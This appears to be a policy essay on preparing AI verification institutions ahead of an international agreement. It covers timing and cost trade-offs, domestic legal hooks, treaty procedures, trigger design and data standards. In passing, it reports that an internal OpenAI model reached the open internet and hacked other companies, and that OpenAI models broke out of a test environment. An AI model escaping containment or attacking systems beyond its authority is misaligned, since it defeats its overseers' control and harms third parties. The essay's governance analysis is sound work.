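We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, reports that in environmental policy, the difficulty of undoing the policy often matters more than the difficulty of undoing the damage. He counts both sunk costs and political inflexibility as making a policy hard to undo, and both would apply to a new agency. It is unclear how far his finding applies to AI, where the damage might come quickly and all at once.

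A long lead time strengthens the case for building early. According to *Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship*, uncertainty discourages investment in projects that are quick to build, but can encourage it, up to a point, in projects that are slow to build. An investor who waits for good news before starting a slow project will miss much of the benefit while building it, and one who starts early can often still stop.

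Building part of an institution and then stopping is a legitimate plan. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1985) models projects that earn nothing until they are complete but whose owners can speed up or slow down spending as information arrives. Most institutions are like this. A government can pass the statute and hire a director, then decide later whether to hire the other 80 staff.

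*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason why delay may be especially harmful for AI. Suppose two countries pause the development of frontier models but keep adding chips. As the chips accumulate, a country that secretly resumed work could reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. Deterring this takes more and more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, that happens 18.9 months after the pause begins. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes cooperation unsustainable from the start. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts. In that scenario, a two-year build started on the first day of the pause would finish about five months too late.

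### The later of two dates

A checked agreement can't begin until both the tool and the institution are ready, so building the institution early helps only if it would otherwise be ready last. A government that knew when the meter would be ready could start building the institution exactly one lead time before that date and avoid both idle inspectors and unnecessary delay. Since nobody knows the date, it makes sense to compare plans by how each would do across the whole range of possible dates.

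This example and its numbers are invented. A tool has a 30% chance of arriving in year 1, a 40% chance in year 3 and a 30% chance in year 6. The institution takes two years to build and then costs $10 million a year to keep idle. The government could instead stop building after 18 months, with the statute, premises and core staff in place but most inspectors not yet hired, and maintain the partly built institution for $1 million a year. Leaders want the agreement as soon as somebody can check compliance. The table gives the delay in years between the tool's arrival and the first possible agreement.

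| Plan | Tool in year 1 | Tool in year 3 | Tool in year 6 | Average delay | Average idle upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start when the tool arrives | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | none |
| Do the first 18 months of work now | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | about $2 million |
| Build fully now | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | $16 million |

If the government builds the full institution now, it will be ready in year 2. If the tool comes in year 1, the institution is a year late, so the average delay is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 years. If the tool comes in year 3, the institution sits idle for one year, and if the tool comes in year 6, it sits idle for four. The average idle time is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.6 years, at $10 million per year.

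If the government stops after 18 months, it still has six months of work to do when the tool arrives in year 3 or year 6. If the tool arrives in year 1, building continues without a break. The average delay is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 years. The core staff wait 1.95 years on average, at $1 million a year.

The first 18 months of work thus remove 1.35 years of delay for about $2 million in upkeep, or roughly $1.4 million per year of delay avoided. The last six months remove only 0.35 more years and add $14 million, or about $40 million per year of delay avoided. This comparison excludes construction costs, apart from interest, because the government eventually pays them under every plan as long as the tool comes and the institution fits it.

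The example assumes that the tool arrives without warning. But a meter that has just passed a hostile test still has to work in real data centres and be trusted by both sides, so officials who follow the tests should often know in advance when it will be ready. With six months' warning, they could finish the partly built institution just as the tool became ready. The average delay would then be 0.3 years, the same as for building fully now, and the upkeep would be $1.6 million instead of $16 million. Before choosing to pre-build fully, it makes sense to check whether paying two people to watch the test results would be cheaper.

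Political demand may come with less warning. Watney, who runs public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that American policy changes little for long periods and then a great deal at once. His examples include NASA and the defence research agency DARPA, which the US created within a year of the Soviet Union launching Sputnik. If a burst of interest lasts a year, an institution with six months of work left can be finished in time, but one with two years left can't. If the burst lasts only three months, both are too late. Early work should therefore be valued by whether it gets the institution ready before interest fades, rather than by the average delay it saves. The possibility of a very short burst is probably the best argument for paying for the last six months of work in advance.

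Partial building also has to leave a real choice about whether to finish. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about companies adopting AI, repeats an older warning that staged spending counts as an option only if the spender has a credible right to continue, a limited loss and a meaningful decision to make later. A half-built inspectorate would fail this test if nobody had the authority to complete it. It would also fail if nobody were willing to close it, because the government would then have committed itself to the whole cost without saying so.

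The core staff can do more than wait. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, where information comes with time alone, from learning by doing, where it comes from using a technology on a larger scale. The paper is about regulating risky technology, but the distinction is useful for institutions too. A team of five that tries out inspections at a volunteer's data centre will find out which definitions operators can exploit, which a government will not learn by waiting for somebody else's meter.

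### Misfit, missing tools and older methods

The institution may not suit the tool that eventually arrives, a case not considered so far. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, with which Congress tried to get ahead of home taping. The personal computer soon left the act with little to regulate. An inspectorate could have the same problem if it trained its staff to read power meters and the eventual agreement relied on network taps.

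How much misfit changes the example depends on which part of the work goes wrong. Suppose the whole institution costs $20 million, spread evenly over the two years, and the last six months go on equipment and training for a particular tool. Suppose also that there is a 40% chance this work suits the wrong tool and has to start again. A government that stopped after 18 months can see the tool before it does this work, so it loses nothing. A government that built the whole institution in advance gains only 0.21 years from the last six months instead of 0.35, and it pays for some of the work twice. The cost per year of delay avoided rises from $40 million to $74 million.

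The next table repeats the calculation under other assumptions. In one case, there is a 20% chance that the agreement needs an entirely different institution, which would waste everything built before the tool arrives. In another, there is a 25% chance that the tool never arrives, in which case the government gives up in year 10. In a variant of that case, it gives up right after year 6, the latest it had expected the tool. In the final case, the tool arrives, but until then a complete institution can use cameras and chip counts to support a cruder agreement, worth half as much per year as the one the tool makes possible.

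| Assumption | First 18 months | Last six months |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.4 | 40 |
| 40% chance of redoing the last six months' work | 1.4 | 74 |
| 20% chance that the whole institution is wrong | 4.3 | 53 |
| 25% chance of no tool, closure in year 10 | 7.2 | 113 |
| 25% chance of no tool, closure after year 6 | 6.3 | 79 |
| Cruder agreement possible while waiting | 1.4 | 12 |

The figures are in millions of dollars per year of delay avoided. The first 18 months of work cost little in every row. The cost of the last six months varies almost tenfold between rows, and it falls most when the institution can do useful work with older methods.

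That last case deserves the most attention in practice, because inspectors can already count chips and check seals. An inspectorate that does this can start work as soon as it is built, without waiting for a new tool. The decision depends on whether leaders would accept a cruder agreement that lets foreign inspectors walk around their data centres. If they would, the government should build the full institution as soon as it can. Otherwise, it should stop after 18 months and finish the work when either the leaders change their minds or the tool arrives.

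*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives similar advice for AI policy in general. It favours investments that are valuable in many scenarios, and for governments it lists technical expertise and the ability to evaluate models and monitor developments. These resemble the first 18 months of work more than the last six months. It also warns that many preparations may not mature in time on the shortest credible timelines. This problem also occurs in the example, where no plan avoids the one-year delay if the tool arrives in year 1.

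### The case for spending almost without limit

Winter and Bullock, both of the Institute for Law & AI, disagree with the assumption so far that $14 million is an amount worth worrying about. They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but should spend an almost unlimited amount of "money, effort, and political capital" on building their capacity to regulate it.

Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions. AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did might arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what its capabilities, benefits and risks will be. Governments will have to oversee it to some extent because it will have major military uses. Building the capacity to oversee it takes years. They conclude that almost anything that even slightly improves the outcome is worth the money, and that the only downside worth weighing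 is harm to innovation. Even if a measure has a 95% chance of being a waste of money, they say, the 5% chance that it isn't justifies the cost a thousand times over.

A measure with a 5% chance of working breaks even if success is worth 20 times its cost, and returns a thousand times its cost on average if success is worth 20,000 times its cost. The $84 million a year that IFP and Watney both want for CAISI would break even with a benefit of about $1.7 billion for each year of spending, and would reach the thousandfold return with about $1.7 trillion. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year. For an invention on the scale of the industrial revolution, the lower figure, which is all the conclusion requires, is easy to believe. The higher one is at least possible, though it is a lot to expect from a single office.

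Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar view by another route. At the values economists normally place on a human life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, spending at least 1% was justified, even with no weight on future generations. For the US, 1% is roughly $300 billion a year, several thousand times CAISI's proposed budget. Jones adds that the answer depends on how effective the spending is. Nobody knows how effective it would be for verification institutions.

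The argument about money therefore holds, at least for a government that accepts the four assumptions, and it changes the answer to the worked example. If having a checked agreement one year earlier is worth even $1 billion, every price in the table is worth paying, including the $113 million, and the government should build fully now. But the $14 million a foundation would spend on idle inspectors could pay for a good part of a test cluster, so a foundation has reason to stop at 18 months even if it agrees with Winter and Bullock about everything else.

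### Experts, attention and choices that are hard to undo

The argument is weaker for the other items on Winter and Bullock's list. The effort involved is mainly that of people who understand the technology, and few of them can be spared from verification research.

In the worked example, taking specialists away from research on the tool could more than cancel the time saved by completing the institution early. Suppose the inspectorate takes ten of the field's 50 or so specialists for its last six months of building, and keeps them while it waits for the tool. If research then runs at four-fifths of its former speed, a tool due in year 3 arrives four and a half months late, and a tool due in year 6 arrives more than 13 months late. The average delay is 0.49 years, but completing the institution early saves only 0.35 years, so the government would get its agreement later. It would also spend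 about $19 million more on upkeep than if it had stopped after 18 months, because the finished institution would sit idle until the delayed tool arrived.

This result depends on the assumed slowdown. If losing a fifth of the specialists slowed the work by only a tenth, completing the institution early would still bring the agreement forward slightly. The break-even point is a slowdown of about 15%.

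Winter and Bullock call recruiting and keeping talented staff the most important factor in building capacity, and admit that private companies can pay orders of magnitude more than governments. To address the shortage, they propose reforming pay and hiring rules and hiring more elite staff than current rules require, so that a reserve exists when an emergency comes. Bullock (2026) points to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has ten times the funding of its American counterpart, as an early success. Their proposal is a good answer over five years, since a government that pays well will draw new people into the field, but over one year it mostly moves existing people between employers.

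They also suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. This suits verification much better than hiring in advance. The experts would keep building the tool until the inspectorate needed them, and until then the government would pay only for clearances, contracts and occasional exercises. Watney, too, expects people to be scarcer than money, though he is thinking more of grantmakers and policy entrepreneurs than of engineers.

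Political attention is harder to expand. Winter and Bullock themselves note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. If a statute for an inspectorate takes up one of the few chances to legislate on AI, the country loses whatever other AI law Congress would have passed instead. A 95% chance of wasting $14 million is tolerable, but much less so if it also means wasting the only AI bill of the session. Legislators may also feel that they have dealt with the subject and not return to it for years.

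They reply that capacity-building is politically realistic. Transparency laws have passed in California and New York, while a treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance of passing soon, so even people who want much stricter rules should support capacity-building while arguing for more. This is a persuasive case for capacity-building over bans, but it does not help much in choosing between two modest proposals that need the same committee's time. Watney's account of sudden policy change suggests a less demanding approach, which is to draft the statute and settle the details now, and save most of the political effort for when legislators are already looking for something to pass.

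The 95% figure also assumes that a failed measure loses only the money spent on it, but some failures do damage. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a measure has a 5% chance of bringing a benefit of 100, a 15% chance of locking governments into a bad standard at a loss of 40, and an 80% chance of doing nothing. The average result is a loss of 1, even before counting the money spent. Higher stakes don't make such a measure worthwhile, because the loss grows along with the benefit.

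Winter and Bullock would agree, because this is their own objection to regulating early. They write that regulatory regimes are stickier than people expect and can be difficult and costly to change. They therefore limit their claim to realistic measures that seem likely to do more good than harm. They want governments to gather information and hire people now, leave binding decisions until more is known, and write rules that agencies can update. (They treat abuse of the new powers as a separate risk, and rely largely on oversight by elected bodies to contain it.) The argument is sound with this limit, but it covers less than "almost unlimited" suggests. It supports paying for inspectors, laboratories and trial runs, but does not by itself support fixing an international definition of pre-training this year, which costs almost nothing and could be very hard to change once several governments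 have built their records around it.

Bullock concedes that he cannot promise everyone will agree on when AI has become advanced enough to need regulating. A reader commented on his article that building the capacity and deciding when to use it are separate decisions, and that the second is harder. The founders of a partly built inspectorate can make some of that decision in advance by writing down who may order the last six months of work and which test result or diplomatic request would be enough. They can also set a date on which the body closes if neither has come. In the version of the example where the tool may never arrive, closing after year 6 instead of year 10 cuts the average cost of a fully built institution from $37 million to $27 million, but leaves the government with nothing ready if the tool arrives in year 7.

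## Legal hooks: which powers and clauses to adopt in advance

An inspectorate needs the legal right to enter private buildings. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants, and the United States ratified it in April 1997. But Congress did not pass the law that opened commercial plants to inspectors until October 1998, and the Commerce Department did not issue its rules until the end of 1999. Inspectors first visited an American commercial plant in May 2000. They already knew how to do the work, so the three-year delay was due to legislation and rule-making. A government that expects to need inspections of data centres could complete much of the legislation and rule-making before it signs an agreement.

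Legal hooks cost little money but compete for legislators' attention, so it matters which ones a government picks.

### Reporting duties and whistleblowers

Transparency duties require companies to disclose information to the public, while reporting duties require them to disclose it confidentially to a government office. Winter and Bullock want both, but would leave confidential reports to national governments because American states generally can't store such material securely.

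Reporting matters for coordination because a government cannot declare its companies' training runs to a rival if it doesn't know about them. Companies can report without any new tool, and a verification tool could later check their reports. Reporting also takes little effort. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule the US government proposed in 2024 would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to its details.

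California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. But these laws leave a large gap. IFP notes that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the open internet and hacked other companies. Neither law has specific requirements for automated research, the activity a pacing agreement would limit. IFP would require companies to disclose how they manage the risk from automated research, but would keep publishing data on the science of AI voluntary.

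Whistleblower protection is useful under almost any agreement, because an employee can reveal a secret project that no sensor has found. California's SB 53 adds protection only for staff whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks, so an engineer who installs chips would have to rely on the state's general law, which covers reports of illegal acts. The European Union protects people who report breaches of EU law, including the EU AI Act since August 2026, but generally not those who report dangers that break no law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect American employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if it is legal. The downsides, according to Winter and Bullock, are a few more frivolous lawsuits and, if the protection is too broad, some risk to trade secrets.

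Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report to their own country's authorities, which is a problem for an international agreement. An employee who told a foreign inspector about a hidden cluster might be committing a crime. A legislature could add a clause now that also protects people who report to any body the government later designates under an AI agreement. The clause would have no effect until the government designated one.

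### Definitions that officials can update

Every such law has to define whom it covers, and new technology can quickly make that definition outdated. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of the time, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying model. Winter and Bullock say this would have made the threshold more or less obsolete within months. That is a little overstated, because the $6 million leaves out earlier experiments and the largest American models cost enough to stay above the threshold. But the law would have missed cheap, highly capable models, and California would have had to pass another bill to include them.

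Winter and Bullock's remedy is to let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition. This makes it less certain whom the law will cover. Earlier versions of SB 1047 had a definition that was easier to update, and legislators probably added the fixed sum to reassure startups that the law would never apply to them. The remedy also raises a constitutional problem in the US, where the Supreme Court has recently limited how much rule-making Congress can hand to agencies. Agencies can also be slow, as they were with the 2024 reporting rule.

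It also matters which parts of the definition the agency can change. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 made manufacturers of digital recorders include a system that stopped people making copies of copies. To allow for new technology, Congress let the Secretary of Commerce approve other copy-protection systems. But the Secretary could not change the definition of a recorder, which was fixed in the statute and left out ordinary computers. When record companies sued the maker of an early portable MP3 player, a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the act did not cover it.

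The EU AI Act has a milder form of the same weakness. The European Commission can change the computing threshold above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and it can designate models below the threshold. But the act regulates models rather than the companies that make them, and the Commission can't change that by itself. Winter and Bullock report that it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one. Disputes over key definitions and scope have also held up legislation, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds in *Toward a Federal Framework* that countries and American states still disagree on them.

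A law written for verification should also cover facilities. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the main bill in Congress all regulate models and their developers, but an inspector checking an "inference only" rule would work in a data centre, which may belong to a different company. The legislature should set limits on which facilities can be covered and let an agency choose within them.

### If-then rules

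An if-then rule takes effect only when a stated condition is met. The legislature can debate it calmly, and it costs companies almost nothing until then. IFP wants CAISI to prepare if-then guidelines under which a certain level of automated research would trigger a safeguard or a release decision. The guidelines would not be binding. IFP thinks their main value is that government and industry would have planned together for a sudden jump in capabilities.

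An if-then rule is the most likely of these hooks to depend on a particular tool. The legislature can avoid this by specifying a result instead of a device, for example by accepting any monitoring method that can tell training from inference in a specified test. It can also require companies to maintain a capability. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), would make leading developers maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. An agreement could later use that ability regardless of which tool the inspectors used.

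### Antitrust safe harbours

In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (September 2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues asked the leading laboratories to immediately set up a pacing framework that the companies would negotiate jointly and third parties would verify. The signatories, who sponsored the New York, Illinois and California laws, think AI is now moving faster than governments can.

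Companies that did this in the United States would run into antitrust law. An agreement between competitors to limit what they produce can be illegal even when they have a good reason for it, and an agreement to slow research looks similar. Winter and Bullock suggest a safe harbour, a promise in law or official guidance that certain conduct will not count as a violation. It would cover specified kinds of safety information that companies share through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Engineers could discuss how to detect disguised training, for example, but the safe harbour would probably not cover the agreement on pace that Bores and colleagues want.

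The narrow version has a precedent in a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. But such a hook can expire, and political objections to the agency involved have held up the law's long-term renewal, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already lets the president authorise competitors to make voluntary agreements for national defence purposes, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under those agreements. Officials used it in the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment. Even with the statute in place, the agreement did not take effect until August 2020, although the national emergency had been declared in March. Lawyers could draft an equivalent agreement for AI now, though it is uncertain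 whether a court would accept pacing AI development as a defence purpose.

Neither version depends on a tool. The main drawback is the risk that companies use safety talks to fix prices or shut out smaller rivals. A safe harbour could reduce this risk by requiring a government official in the room and a record of each meeting, and by excluding any discussion of prices or customers.

### What was in force or pending in December 2026

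| Law or bill | Status | What it offers for coordination |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, some whistleblower protection |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed December 2025, due to take effect January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports |
| SB 315, Illinois | Enacted 2026 | Similar frontier safety duties |
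| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Reports to a regulator, thresholds the Commission can change |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Federal reporting, audits, whistleblower protection, renewal of the 2015 cyber law |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | Federal reporting, audits, emergency orders |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in June. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and would have given CAISI a statutory basis. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, and within days, on 23 July, the sponsors introduced a narrower and stricter version of the draft, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, describes the bill as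 the product of seven weeks of revision, during which the deadline for reporting incidents fell from 15 days to 72 hours. The sponsors could respond to the incident so quickly and in such detail because they already had a draft.

Congress has not passed the bill. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed only that it had been referred to two committees. That month, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and President Trump as still opposed to regulation. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. Members of the next Congress want stronger rules, but Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* (2026) points out that their bills will have to survive a presidential veto. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes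 this. For advocates, it means the modest clauses have the best chance of passing, and a finished text should be ready for the next incident.

The FRONTIER Act's provision for adjusting its computing and spending thresholds deserves fixing before then. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, an official in the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Raising them would spare small companies as computing gets cheaper, but it would not help with a dangerous model trained below the threshold, the problem DeepSeek exposed in SB 1047.

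The bill would also take away hooks by stopping states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits, and incident reports. It is aimed at state laws like the three in the table. The June draft went further and would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. LawAI, the institute where Winter and Bullock work, argued that the June draft should not pass as it stood, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

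Giving up state laws in exchange for federal duties is probably worthwhile for coordination between countries, because only the federal government can make declarations to Beijing. But a later administration might stop enforcing the federal duties after the states have lost the power to replace them. Congress could guard against this by letting the state laws take effect again if the federal duties lapse.

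### Devices in treaty law

A treaty normally binds a country only after its government has ratified it, which in the US requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. If every technical change needs the same vote, the treaty will always lag behind chip technology. Diplomats have three well-tested ways to reduce the delay.

Governments can begin with a framework convention, which creates meetings, a secretariat and a duty to exchange information, and leave limits to later protocols. The ozone treaties are the usual precedent. Governments negotiated the Vienna Convention, which set no limits on any chemical, from early 1982 to March 1985. Formal talks on the Montreal Protocol, which did set limits, ran from December 1986 to September 1987. The protocol thus took nine months, compared with more than three years for the convention. Those three years are an upper bound on the time saved by having the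 convention in place, because nobody can say how much of that time governments would have had to spend anyway.

The framework was only one reason for this speed. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and industry was beginning to accept substitutes. By contrast, governments signed a climate framework in 1992, but its first protocol with binding targets, the Kyoto Protocol, did not take effect until 2005. A framework convention on AI would need no tool, and diplomats could add an "inference only" protocol once a meter worked. But the convention would take up scarce negotiators, and leaders might treat signing it as enough.

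Technical annexes with a faster amendment procedure help later, when an existing treaty's numbers are out of date. In June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol met in London, where they tightened the limits on chemicals the protocol already covered and also added new chemicals. The tighter limits went through a faster procedure called an "adjustment", which binds every party without ratification, and took effect in March 1991. The new chemicals required a formal amendment, which took effect 17 months later, in August 1992, and then bound only the countries that had ratified it.

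In an AI treaty, such an annex could contain a size limit for data centres or a list of chips. Negotiators should also try to make the annex procedure cover new kinds of hardware. Otherwise, adding a new kind of chip would require the slow route, as adding the new chemicals did. Rival powers are unlikely to accept the Montreal Protocol's rule that a majority can adopt adjustments if consensus fails. They may prefer the arrangement in New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the US and Russia. It let a joint commission agree changes to the treaty's protocol without ratification, provided that these did not affect substantive rights or obligations.

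Provisional application means that governments start following a treaty before it formally enters into force. The break-up of the Soviet Union delayed ratification of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft. The parties agreed to apply it provisionally from 17 July 1992, and inspections began. The treaty fully entered into force almost four months later, on 9 November.

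Four months could matter a lot if AI research were accelerating. But a government can provisionally apply only the treaty terms that its domestic law already allows. An American president could share government data on the day of signing, but could not send foreign inspectors into a private data centre without the legal power to do so. Provisional application is therefore much more useful to a country that has already adopted the necessary domestic powers.

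### How to write a trigger

A trigger needs a condition, someone to decide whether it has been met, and a stated consequence. For the meter, a statute might provide that:

- the minister may order monitoring devices into data centres above 50 megawatts once two of three named laboratories report that such a device caught disguised training in 95% of trials;
- the trials must include attempts by paid experts to fool the device;
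- the order lapses after two years unless parliament renews it.

The condition is a test result, so any device that passes can satisfy it. The laboratories judge the result, which makes it harder for a minister to act on a hunch. The word "may" leaves room to refuse if the devices prove prohibitively expensive.

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility shows the danger of making such conditions too strict. The Bank set it up after the West African Ebola epidemic to get money to poor countries quickly in the next outbreak. Investors bought high-interest bonds and would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met conditions fixed in advance. For a coronavirus, the conditions were that at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began, at least 250 people had died, including at least 20 in a second country, and cases were still growing according to a set formula.

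The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The company that checked the conditions confirmed only on 17 April, 11 weeks later, that the outbreak had met them. The facility then released about $196 million for 64 countries, or roughly $3 million each. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people without triggering the bonds, because too few people died in any second country. The facility also had a smaller cash fund that officials could release at their discretion, which did pay out for Ebola.

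The conditions were strict because investors wanted indisputable proof before they lost their money. Rival governments will be at least as suspicious about letting inspectors in or stopping a training run, so an AI agreement will also tend to set conditions that are too strict.

To see the downside of strictness, suppose negotiators have three independent warning signs, each of which appears in 80% of real emergencies and 10% of quiet years. In practice, the signs would not be quite independent.

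| Trigger requires | Real emergencies caught | False alarms in a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| All three signs | 51% | 0.1% |
| Any two signs | 90% | 2.8% |
| Any one sign | 99% | 27% |

The best row depends on what the trigger does. If it only obliges the parties to meet and exchange data within a week, a false alarm every four years is tolerable, and one sign should be enough. If it halts training at every large data centre, negotiators might want two signs and a human decision. The World Bank's facility set demanding conditions for releasing most of its money, but it could have released a larger share earlier, on weaker evidence. It would also help to set a deadline for the human decision and avoid any condition that requires time to pass, like the 12 weeks.

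The parties also have to be able to see the condition. In August 2026 the White House and leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of new models, which the administration does not plan to publish. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, possibly by classified tests. Nolan also cites a person familiar with the briefing who said officials had not clearly defined the main terms. A foreign government cannot rely on a trigger it cannot read, and smaller American companies complain of the same problem, though secrecy may make the tests harder to game.

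### Powers that invite abuse

Officials who hold a new power may use it too soon or against the wrong people. Winter and Bullock accept that regulators with new tools may start to see problems everywhere, and that a government could use its capacity to entrench itself or punish opponents. They cite the recent dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which the department appeared to them to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a company over a contract negotiation.

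This is why they left wider emergency powers off their list, which consists of information-gathering, whistleblower protection, model evaluations, better hiring, stronger security at the laboratories, and flexible rules. They argue that these measures are not easily abused, because receiving reports doesn't give an agency the power to shut anyone down. They also suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, though nobody has yet shown that this technology is reliable.

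The argument about information is mostly right. A reporting duty can expose secrets, and a hostile administration could single out reports from a company it dislikes, but this does less harm than an order to stop work. IFP applies a similar test to new measures and would reject any regulatory apparatus likely to be misused, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. A right to install meters falls between a reporting duty and an order to stop work. It gives officials access to private buildings and some leverage over their owners, so it should need a stronger trigger than a reporting duty.

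Leaving out emergency powers may not make abuse less likely. In a crisis, a government without a suitable power will probably stretch an unsuitable one, as the US administration did with export controls in the summer of 2026. The FRONTIER Act would instead let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The secretary would need to make a new finding to renew a final order. The developer could request a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could also go to court. Trahan's office says no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds by any other route.

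That last provision might leave the government with less arbitrary power than it has today. But officials could still get around it by citing export controls or some other purpose, and the summary gives no maximum number of renewals. A government that already has broad emergency powers and often uses them would probably do better to adopt a narrow power that displaces them. Where no such powers exist, Winter and Bullock's caution makes more sense, and the legislature could start with reporting duties and leave the emergency clause in draft.

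## Data standards and test facilities: what to fix now and what to leave open

Legally required reports are of little use to a rival government if every company reports differently. One operator might count the chips it has bought, another might count the chips it has switched on, and a third might report the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. Governments and companies have to agree on a format before anyone can compare the figures. The main risk is fixing the wrong things too early, because changing a standard is much harder than writing one.

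### What almost any tool will need

A tool-neutral standard covers what inspectors will want to know whichever tool they use, such as where the chips are. A tool-specific standard covers how one device or method works, such as how often a power meter takes a reading. A planner can tell them apart by asking whether inspectors would still want the information if the tool failed its hostile test.

A chip registry, which lists each AI chip's identifier, type, owner and location, would certainly be useful. Sellers can most easily record a chip when they sell it, because anyone tracing it later depends on owners who may not want to answer. IFP wants the US export-control bureau to track sales of American chips. The longer the registry is delayed, the more chips it will miss. If sales double every year, a registry that starts now and covers only new chips would, in two years, include 75% of all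 the chips ever sold. One that starts a year later would include only 50% by the same date.

The registry should record the type of each chip and leave any conversion into a common unit to a separate table. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers, so a chip's value in "H100 equivalents" already depends on the kind of work. Officials can quickly update a conversion table, but they can't easily recover chip types that were never recorded.

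Data-centre declarations are the next candidate. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists properties that inspectors could check now or in the near future, including the amount of computing power, its location, its split between training and inference, and the source of training data. These would make sensible headings for a declaration, though no mature tool can yet check the split between training and inference, so its place on the list is optimistic.

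Definitions of terms such as "training" are harder to settle now. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model spends much of its time generating answers, which is inference. The developer's software then adjusts the model according to how good the answers were. Some future models may also learn continuously while people use them. If negotiators fix a definition of "training" now, they may have to reopen it within a year or two.

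Operators can avoid much of this problem by recording quantities instead of categories. For each job, they could log the start and end times, the number and type of chips, the number format, and whether the job changed the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Negotiators could decide later what counts as training and apply that definition to old records. For example, 10,000 H100s running for 30 days at 40% of their top speed perform about 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors could calculate this total from the log and compare it with the eventual limit, whether that was 10²⁴ or 10²⁶. The log's fields can therefore be permanent, while the limit stays in an annex that officials can update.

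Engineers also need to know which claims to check. Amodo asks companies and governments for guidance on this, because some tools can check several rules and others only one. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, examine how to turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims. An early list of such claims could speed up development of the tools as well as prepare the institutions, since it would keep the very few people in this field from working on claims that no government cares about.

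The standard for incident reports is the easiest of these to agree on. Any regulator will want to know when the incident began, which model was involved, what it did, whether the company has regained control and who else is at risk. With a common format, a company could send the same report to California and Brussels, and a government could later pass it to a foreign partner.

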